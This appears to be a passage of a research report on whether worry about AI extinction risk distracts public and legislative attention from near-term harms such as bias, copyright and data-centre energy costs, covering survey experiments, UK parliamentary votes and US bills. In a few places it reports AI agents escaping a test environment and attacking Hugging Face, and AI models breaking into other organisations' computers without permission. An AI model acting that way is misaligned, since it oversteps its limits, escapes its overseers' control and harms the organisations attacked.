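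Researchers adjust a P value by raising it to account for the number of tests. The crudest method multiplies the P value by that number, so with the June experiment's 24 hypotheses, 0.04 would become 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi used a less strict method that raised one P value from 0.04 to 0.25, which is still far from significant.

### What reading about extinction changed

The table compares people who read the headlines about extinction with the control group.

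| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
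| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. The June result on the same scale was almost as large. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about half as large relative to the scale's length, and it was not statistically significant after the correction.

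Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks rose, whereas they should have fallen if talk of extinction distracts people. But only the February rise in capability remained significant after the correction.

The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May. It is plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold, but it is about as strong as evidence as a value of 0.049. The correction reduces false positives by making real effects easier to miss, which is a drawback here because it favours the study's reported finding of no effect. A better test is whether the fall happened again.

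It didn't. In June the perceived impact of immediate risks rose slightly, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.146. The 95% range for the June effect is therefore roughly

$$0.11 \pm 1.96\times 0.146,\quad\text{or } -0.18 \text{ to } +0.40$$

The June data are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not with a fall of 0.42 points. The same calculation rules out falls of more than about 0.2 points for likelihood and for capability on the ten-point scale.

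The June experiment differed from the one in May, though. It included no British participants, so it would have missed an effect confined to Britain. Participants also rated every statement in each category, while those in May rated one chosen at random. Either difference could explain why the fall disappeared, but with 69 hypotheses, chance is at least as good an explanation.

More basically, the experiment's five headlines about extinction were unlikely to distract people much from bias. They didn't mention bias, and they moved people's views on extinction itself by only 3% to 7% of the length of the scale.

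### What people made of the result

In June, participants generally thought that AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and that existential risks were less likely. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would presumably be worse than biased decisions. Many people may give anything very bad a high score, and a scale that stops at ten leaves little room to go higher. If so, these ratings don't show well whether people grasp how much worse extinction would be.

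The experiments provide decent evidence that beliefs about long-term and present AI risks don't trade off sharply, and much weaker evidence that one increases the other. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, whose title suggests that one does increase the other, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's more careful statement in the university's announcement fits the data better. She said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

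### Did headlines about present harms reduce fear of extinction?

The same experiments could test the opposite effect, that near-term issues crowd out fear of superintelligence. One group read only about immediate dangers and then rated existential risks. If the crowding-out claim is right, that group should have rated those risks lower than the control group did.

The article charts every group's average ratings in June, but its text doesn't estimate or test this effect. The researchers have put their data online, so someone else could calculate it. Given the precision of the other June results, a test would probably have detected a change of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

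The best-known experiment on distraction doesn't test whether near-term AI issues crowd out concern about superintelligence, and no one has yet published the comparison that would. The result could differ from the one for headlines about extinction, because people probably have less settled views on superintelligence than on misinformation.

### Making the messages compete

Participants in the Zurich experiments could rate every risk highly, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

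The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. A message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling more often than as the least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all, which is plenty for a reliable ranking.

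Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. The messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the three organisations behind the study, describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics". In the full paper, however, existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

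A ranking like this is limited evidence of how people feel, because one theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. If a terrible accident made all 18 messages twice as alarming, people would still pick one best and one worst from each set of four, and the scores might not change. MaxDiff therefore measures something close to salience, while Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are closer to concern, so the two results don't conflict.

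The result also depends on how well the researchers wrote each message. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message makes up a third of the score. The researchers kept the messages similar in length, but they couldn't rule out that someone else would write better ones about extinction.

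### Campaigners with an uncomfortable finding

Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the study. It argues that the public must be mobilised to demand rules for AI, so it is best read as research for a campaign.

They believe that AI could cause human extinction and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no apparent reason to make those warnings look ineffective. But their own survey in five countries that June had already led them to focus on jobs and children, and they present the message test as validation of that approach, so a test by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

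Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why talk of extinction has little effect: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test didn't cover any of these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they are applying theories from other fields and have no direct evidence that the theories hold for AI.

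They plan to start with near-term harms and end up with rules that also cover catastrophic ones. For example, public anger over chatbots linked to teenagers' suicides might lead to compulsory safety testing and independent audits, which could also catch more dangerous systems. If that worked, near-term issues would help the cause of people who fear superintelligence. But they admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

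They also found a small sign that the two subjects can gain attention together. In August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide, Google searches about AI and suicide jumped. Searches for "AI extinction" rose too, though from a very low level. They treat the second rise as a side effect of the first, but it is still the opposite of crowding out, at least for a few weeks. Search data are volatile, and one episode isn't enough to tell whether this would happen again.

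### Does the danger need a date or an example?

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk partly to its being a long-term threat. An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt this explanation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 study in which researchers told Americans that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060, while a control group received no date.

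People told to expect the change within two years were not significantly more alarmed than those told to expect it in 36 years. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The study was about jobs, and people might react differently to the risk of extinction. But the result suggests that campaigners wouldn't gain much just by persuading people that superintelligence is coming sooner.

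A concrete example may have more effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the research firm held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how much they like what they are hearing. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, and tested them separately on conservative and liberal men and women.

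The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, which were meant to make the warnings about catastrophe that followed more credible. In July, those warnings relied on statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' statements with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible, whereas in July it had seemed like conjecture.

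The evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For instance, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. No group heard the warnings without first hearing about jobs and data centres, so the tests can't show whether the near-term material helped or got in the way. At most, they show that hearing about present problems first did not stop people from taking the warnings seriously.

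Participants also supported the six policies presented to them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies ranged from government testing of AI systems to more local control over data centres. A politician could apparently win support for safety rules without mentioning extinction.

### Newer experiments on frightening articles

No experiment from 2026 seems to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's design, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. The researchers mainly tested whether describing AI as if it were human changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they had 718 Americans read neutral articles with or without such language, and found little or no difference.

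Another 97 people answered questions before and after reading what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. The researchers judged the changes in their answers using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change.

Readers took a worse view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a real change. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37 to 1. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly moved, and the evidence favoured no meaningful change by 7 to 1. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

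The result on work is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, since reading frightening articles didn't make people think AI was less likely to take over human jobs. But the questions were about whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them, which readers could answer without revealing any worry about unemployment. The packet also mixed catastrophic risks with other harms, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of reading about extinction.

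The other results are less solid than they look. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and they changed the questions on both safety testing and loss of control between the two rounds. If the second set was harder to agree with, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The change in questions could also have hidden a rise in fear of losing control.

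Longer and livelier exposure seems to have a larger effect on fear of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a book talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

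An audience that starts at 50% isn't much like the general public, and its members had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. There was also no comparison group. Still, a shift of 20 percentage points suggests that the effect of five headlines is a poor guide to how far a more sustained argument can move people. A larger effect on fear of extinction might also have larger side effects on concern about other harms, but the reported changes were all about extinction, so they don't show whether it did.

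### What a few minutes of reading can't measure

By the time Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments, leading AI scientists and company heads had already publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The control group read no headlines in the study, but many of its members had probably seen plenty outside it, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more. If a year of such news had already distracted people in both groups from bias and misinformation, the comparison would have missed it.

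The experiments also measured the effect of adding headlines, but an editor with limited space has to replace one article with another. A newspaper that runs a long article on superintelligence may drop one on biased hiring software. Neither the extinction group nor the control group read anything about bias, so the comparison couldn't measure the effect of losing such an article.

Most importantly, the participants did not have to divide a limited resource. Suppose a charity's trustees have $10 million for AI research. After hearing a talk about extinction, they are as worried about bias as before, but they move $4 million from bias to superintelligence. A survey of the trustees' concerns would find no distraction, even though research on bias had lost $4 million. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against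 distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered in the first half of 2024 and Trippenbach's in October 2025, both before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. If Engagious is right that a real incident made catastrophe plausible to people who had dismissed it, existential risk might do better in a message test today. It might also compete more strongly with other worries about AI, because people are unlikely to set aside those worries for a danger they find implausible.

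A better experiment would give every participant ten headlines and vary the mix. Some would read ten about present harms, some ten about extinction and some five of each. The researchers would ask how worried people were about each problem, have them divide real money between charities working on them, and repeat both measures a month later. If the mix of headlines changed how people divided the money but not how worried they were, coverage of one problem would be drawing money away from the other without reducing concern about it.

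Even that would only cover the public, and not legislators, who decide under pressure from parties, lobbyists and constituents.

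## How copyright, corporate influence and energy costs take up lawmakers' time

A legislature can ignore a problem that worries most voters while spending weeks on one that few would mention to a pollster. Its members have limited time, as Hilgartner and Bosk's model would suggest, and a government can pass only so many bills in a year. Whether lawmakers take up a problem depends partly on how serious it is and partly on whether anything obliges them to deal with it soon.

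An issue is more likely to get lawmakers' attention if they can see who is losing from it, and if those people belong to organisations that will write letters and pay for lawyers. It also helps if a committee already covers the issue or a relevant bill is already in progress. A deadline may help most. When a company applies to build a data centre, the council has to approve or refuse it, and when a law orders ministers to publish a report by March, somebody has to write it. Developers don't need a council's permission to build a superintelligence, so no application forces a decision about it.

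### How copyright took over a data bill

AI companies train their models on billions of texts, pictures and recordings, many of them under copyright. In December 2024 the British government consulted the public on four options for what the law should allow. It preferred the one that would let companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* explains that this put the burden on creators to object.

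Parliament was then considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was meant to make better use of data in public services and the economy. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, later told MPs that the bill was "never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). But it dealt with data and was already moving through Parliament, so Baroness Kidron used it to propose protections for creators. Kidron is a digital rights campaigner and an independent member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house. Peers passed her amendments in January 2025 (Llewelyn, 2025, *UK Government defeated in House of Lords over protecting copyright*).

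The government had the amendments removed in the House of Commons. A bill normally becomes law only when both houses agree on its text, so this one went back and forth between them for a month. The table shows the main votes.

| 2025 | House | For the copyright amendment | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lords | 145 | 126 |
| Early May | Commons | 88 | 287 |
| 12 May | Lords | 272 | 125 |
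| 19 May | Lords | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June | Lords | 242 | 116 |
| 3 June | Commons | 185 | 317 |

The Lords figures for 12 May come from the official record, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). For 19 May, UK Parliament lists 289 votes in favour, although newspapers reported 287. Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright* reports the first Commons vote. The MP Valerie Vaz (2025) reports the last, and adds that MPs rejected the amendment because it would have cost public money.

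Kidron asked for less as the dispute went on. In May she wanted rules requiring AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. According to UK Parliament's summary, by 2 June she was asking ministers to state their view on the scale of copyright infringement and bring forward a draft bill.

IAPP's *UK Parliament advances Data Use and Access Bill, awaits royal assent* lists Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa among the campaign's supporters. The Independent's *Government suffers third defeat over copyright protection against AI* reports that John called the government "absolute losers". On 19 May, 18 Labour peers voted against their own government, according to LBC.

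Copyright also had supporters in MPs' own constituencies, whereas few MPs can have had a constituent who had been harmed by superintelligence. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, told Kyle that Britain has 2.5 million creative workers. That averages about 3,800 for each of the 650 MPs. Another member said many of his constituents felt AI companies had already scraped their work.

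The BBC's *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives* reports that ministers replied that settling one issue early would get in the way of solving the rest. Kyle told MPs, though, that he regretted the way the consultation and the bill had "collided", and that naming a preferred option had made him seem to take sides.

The government eventually kept the transparency rules out of the bill, while Kyle set up a cross-party working group, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*. To get the bill through, ministers agreed to publish a progress statement within six months and a full report, with an economic assessment, within nine. A minister used these deadlines to hurry peers along, saying the clock "only starts ticking once this Bill has passed", according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The bill became law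 on 19 June 2025.

### What creators got for all that attention

Creators had failed to change copyright law, but they had ensured that officials would spend the next nine months working on it. The technology department, DSIT, shared the work with the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office, according to its progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The UK government's final *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 18 March. Officials had read each of the 11,520 responses to the consultation. At ten minutes per response, that would take 1,920 hours, or roughly a year of one person's working time.

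Computer Weekly reports that only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out plan. Many of the responses repeated template letters that interested organisations had distributed, so the 3% is better evidence of how well the creative industries had organised than of public opinion. The response still led ministers to drop the opt-out as their preferred option, but they declined to reform copyright until they were confident of the results. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on the issue, called this nothing more than a delay. Mondaq's *Unfinished Works* similarly describes the outcome as indefinite further consultation.

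The dispute was still going in autumn 2026. In August, Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, pressed the Labour politician to protect musicians. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for compulsory disclosure of training data and had gathered 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied to it the same month, promising only to look at best practice.

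On 13 October Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which minister was now in charge of AI and copyright, because she couldn't tell after a reorganisation of departments. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked what had happened to the consultation ministers had planned for the summer on digital copies of people's voices and faces. AI and copyright had held the committee's attention for nearly two years, evidently without anyone in government being clearly responsible for it.

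Courts can force a decision on copyright when ministers delay, though it may not be the decision people were waiting for. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The High Court ruled in November 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that many of the most interesting claims had been dropped at trial. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement left the general question of AI training open. It also took up none of Congress's time, so even a very large copyright dispute need not take lawmakers' time away from other issues.

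### How a data centre can raise its neighbours' bills

It took a campaign to get Parliament to consider copyright. Electricity costs draw lawmakers' attention more easily, because nearly every household gets a bill and notices when it goes up.

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills. In many American markets, the most expensive power station needed in a given hour sets the price for all the electricity sold in that hour, so a large new user can raise the price for everyone. The data centre may also need new lines, substations or power stations, and utilities usually recover those costs through the rates all their customers pay, unless regulators make the data centre cover its own.

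The cost of the grid can also go the other way, because a big new customer helps to pay for what is already there. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour then carries a charge of 5 cents, on top of the cost of fuel. A 200-megawatt data centre that runs all year uses about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours more. If connecting it adds $150 million a year to the utility's costs, the charge becomes

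$$\frac{\$650\text{ million}}{11.75\text{ billion kWh}}\approx 5.5\text{ cents}$$

and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays about $53 more a year. If connecting it adds only $50 million, the charge falls to about 4.7 cents and the household saves about $32. In general, bills rise when

$$\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta Q}>\frac{C}{Q}$$

where *C* is the utility's fixed cost, *Q* is its sales, and the left-hand side is the extra cost for each extra unit sold. In the example, the break-even point is about $88 million.

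A data centre can therefore be good or bad for its neighbours, depending on how much construction it requires and who pays for it. If the utility builds power lines for a data centre and the company then cancels, the neighbours may have to pay for them. Companies and residents can disagree even when both quote honest figures, and someone has to decide between them.

Most of those decisions are local. A town has to rule on a planning application, and a utility or grid operator has to approve a connection. Sometimes voters decide directly, as in the local ballot measures of November 2026. Texas instead paused approvals in August 2026 for grid connections, which most data centres need in order to run. Disputes like these take up a lot of time in local councils and state offices, but hardly anybody there would otherwise have spent that time on superintelligence.

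Energy does compete for time in Congress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent on the left, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites if they can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. At full power all year, 20 megawatts would supply about 17,500 households like the one in the example.

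The pause would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Under those laws, new data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was expected to introduce a matching bill in the House. Sanders's bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

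### Corporate influence as an issue and as an activity

In this debate, "corporate influence" can mean the political concern that a few AI companies and their owners are gaining too much wealth and power, or it can mean things those companies do, such as lobbying lawmakers and paying for election advertising. The concern competes with superintelligence for lawmakers' attention. Lobbying and advertising can change how much attention lawmakers give to any issue, including superintelligence and copyright.

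Corporate power is at a disadvantage as a political issue because its harms are spread across everyone, which makes it hard to point to a victim comparable to an illustrator who has lost her commissions. Politicians therefore tend to attach it to something more concrete. Sanders lists the fortunes of five technology billionaires in the findings of his data-centre bill, and one of his conditions for ending the pause is that Americans share in the wealth AI produces.

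In 2024, Politico described a loose campaign by technology companies to change how Congress saw AI. IBM and Meta led it, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Their lobbyists argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

Politico reported that some lawmakers had become less alarmed about advanced AI. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he said that being scared wasn't enough to justify a law and that he needed to know what harm it would prevent. The Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer pictured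 "an army of evil robots".

The timing fits the claim that lobbying changed their minds, but other explanations fit too. Lieu and Obernolte had spent a year studying AI, and the disaster some people had warned of in 2023 hadn't happened. Lobbyists also prefer to talk to lawmakers who are likely to agree with them, so Obernolte might have held much the same views without the meetings. People who feared AI were spending money in Washington as well. Even so, it would be surprising if the chair of a task force were unaffected by months of hearing the same argument from companies with so much at stake.

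If the lobbying did work, it wasn't an example of crowding out, because the lobbyists attacked the case for regulating advanced AI directly instead of taking up lawmakers' time with copyright or energy. They found the weak point in that case, which Lieu raised when he asked for an identifiable harm.

Companies can also influence lawmakers without meeting or lobbying them, when ministers worry about losing their investment. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports that ministers put off a law on advanced AI partly because they feared it would discourage investment, especially by American firms.

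Election spending works more slowly, by helping to decide who wins seats and by warning other politicians that they could be targeted. In the 2026 campaign, the political action committees backed by Meta and OpenAI gave candidates a reason to avoid talking about AI safety. But some candidates may have benefited from having these committees as opponents, since most voters already distrusted the companies.

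### Laws aimed at superintelligence itself

Superintelligence has few of the features that get an issue onto a legislature's agenda. It has no victims yet, no existing law covers it, and no deadline forces lawmakers to decide. British and American attempts to legislate on advanced AI dealt with this differently.

| Measure | Main effect | Near-term issues | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bill on advanced AI, promised in 2024 | Companies submit large models for safety tests | None at first; ministers later planned to add copyright | Absent from the government's programme in May |
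| Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Stops construction until Congress regulates AI | Electricity, jobs, the environment, subsidies | Sent to a Senate committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | None among the main provisions | Long odds in Congress |

The British plan was the most modest. TechMarketView (2025) describes a short bill that would have required companies to submit models like those behind ChatGPT to the AI Security Institute, a government body that already tested such systems. The bill was meant to address existential risks, but Parliament could have supported it without agreeing that superintelligence was coming, as long as it agreed that the models should be checked.

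Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took the opposite approach. They announced their ban on 3 September as "forthcoming legislation" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

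Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual definition, which requires far more than matching people, and a lawyer could argue that some systems already on sale meet it. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill gives a narrower description, a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Which description applies could decide whether the bill bans a future technology or a current product. Both descriptions cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

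As a political issue, superintelligence lacks a permanent department in government and companies with a reason to help finish the rules. Much of the bill would create both. A new department would write the rules, and companies would have to pause their work until it finished.

By then, the sponsors could also point to something close to victims. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing cases in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' computers without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. None of those systems was a superintelligence, but a company whose computers an AI has attacked is a much better answer to Lieu's question than a thought experiment.

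The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". The article also says the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

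### What counts of speeches and bills can show

Nobody seems to have published a count comparing how often lawmakers mention copyright, energy and superintelligence. Figures for single debates are easier to find. The Commons debate on copyright of 22 May 2025 had 65 contributions from 21 speakers, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). The Lords debate of 2 June had 37, also from 21 speakers. A minister told peers that copyright was by then the only issue still holding up the bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

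These numbers are a crude measure of the attention copyright received, though they make it look important, because a contribution can be a long speech or a one-line interruption. In the Commons debate, one MP told Kyle that Kate Bush had been "the love of my life" since the age of nine, and another used part of her turn to praise Girls Aloud. Both also asked about copyright, but an automatic count would treat each contribution the same as a detailed speech on enforcement.

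Keyword searches can mislead. Kyle, the technology secretary, warned in that debate of "an existential threat to the nature of the creative sector". A search for "existential threat" in debates on AI would count him as raising existential risk, although he was talking about musicians' incomes, so anyone who runs such a search needs to read the results.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the British government's plans for the parliamentary session, announced 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plan among them for further regulation of AI and nothing on AI and copyright, so neither advanced AI nor copyright had a bill of its own. The closest was a bill on economic growth that would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

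In the United States, Sanders's moratorium bill is about both energy and existential risk. Someone sorting bills by title would put it under energy, but in its findings Sanders quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and cites a call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence. If each bill could have only one label, a count would show this one as energy gaining at the expense of existential risk.

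### Did copyright push out Britain's AI bill?

Showing that copyright displaced superintelligence takes more than long debates on copyright. It requires evidence that a measure on superintelligence would have gone ahead if lawmakers hadn't spent that time on copyright.

Britain's planned bill on advanced AI is the best candidate. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in the King's Speech to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists, complained at the time that this meant a focus on "end-of-the-world harms", which AI firms had used to distract lawmakers from copyright. (Its readers had a stake in the matter, since publishers own a great deal of copyright.)

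Contrary to that complaint, talk of doomsday did not keep copyright off the agenda. The government's promise left out copyright, but the issue later delayed a major bill and took up officials' time in three public bodies.

Copyright, a near-term issue, seems to have kept a measure designed for long-term risks from getting its own bill. By June 2025, TechMarketView reported, ministers had dropped a short bill on advanced models and planned a longer one that would include copyright. It attributed the change largely to fierce opposition to the copyright proposals. A wider bill takes longer to write and gives more people a reason to oppose it.

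But the bill was already late for another reason. According to City AM, ministers first hoped to publish it before Christmas 2024, then put it off until at least the summer because they were reconsidering it in light of the American government's dislike of regulation. TechMarketView also mentions the wish to align with the Trump administration. Ministers would still have worried about Washington and investment if nobody in the Lords had cared about copyright.

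In March 2026 the government put off copyright reform indefinitely. If copyright had been the main obstacle, ministers could then have gone back to the short bill on testing, and the King's Speech in May was the natural moment. They didn't, which suggests that the other reasons were enough to stop the bill on their own.

An unresolved dispute can block a bill even when nobody is debating it. In the spring of 2025, Kidron and her allies turned a bill about data into a fight about copyright, and they would have found this even easier with a bill about AI. A minister who remembered that fight might well have decided not to introduce one. No public evidence shows that any minister reasoned this way, and displacement of this kind would be hard to detect, since a bill that is never introduced produces no debates or votes to count.

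Copyright probably contributed to the delay of Britain's AI bill, but there isn't good evidence that it was decisive. The months of votes in 2025 are weaker evidence than they seem, because they took up time meant for a data bill that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Copyright more plausibly delayed the AI bill by taking up officials' time. The technology department was responsible for both copyright and advanced AI, and the law gave it a deadline for copyright. Records of how many of its staff moved from advanced AI to copyright after June 2025, if any did, would be much better evidence than the length of the debates.

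### One senator, two bills

Sanders, for example, has advanced both issues together. He had been speaking about AI in the Senate since at least February 2026, when he told colleagues that it was the start of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). He introduced the data-centre bill a month later and the ban on superintelligence six months after that.

Sanders's data-centre bill used a near-term issue to raise a long-term one. He couldn't easily force Congress to decide about superintelligence, but companies need to build data centres, and his bill would have made them wait until the government had the power to review AI products for, among other things, the threat they pose to "the future of humanity". Because the bill combined these safety reviews with measures on electricity bills and union labour at building sites, its supporters would have backed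 all three even if they cared about only one.

Combining the issues may also have won Sanders allies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had joined forces against data centres, and describes the same political realignment in the fight over superintelligence. Though they disagree about almost everything, the two may find it easier to work together on a second AI issue after the first. So far this is mostly a guess, since neither bill had a clear path to becoming law.

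Sanders also put superintelligence in a separate bill in September. Its main provisions leave out electricity, jobs and subsidies, although he had fought for all of them in March. After a summer of alarming incidents, he may no longer have needed the near-term issues to win support for action on superintelligence. He may also have wanted to keep the bill from becoming harder to pass, as the British bill did once it had to deal with copyright as well.

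Sanders's example counts against the strictest version of crowding out, in which a politician who takes up electricity costs has no attention left for superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence about Congress as a whole, because he is one senator and introducing a bill takes up little of anyone else's time. Time becomes scarce later, when a committee has to choose which bills get a hearing. If the commerce committee had one free day and spent it on data centres because voters were angry about electricity costs, superintelligence could still lose out, even though the same senator had sponsored both bills.

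## What lawmakers know and say about superintelligence

Most legislators have never had to vote on superintelligence, so Sanders's bills are a poor guide to what his colleagues think about it. People who have briefed lawmakers on it in person provide better evidence, but nearly all of them are campaigners, so their accounts need checking against surveys and the public record.

### Congressional staff in 2023

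In May and June 2023, a researcher who posts online as Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington. Orpheus worked for the Center for AI Safety, which published that year's one-sentence warning about extinction. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the meetings.

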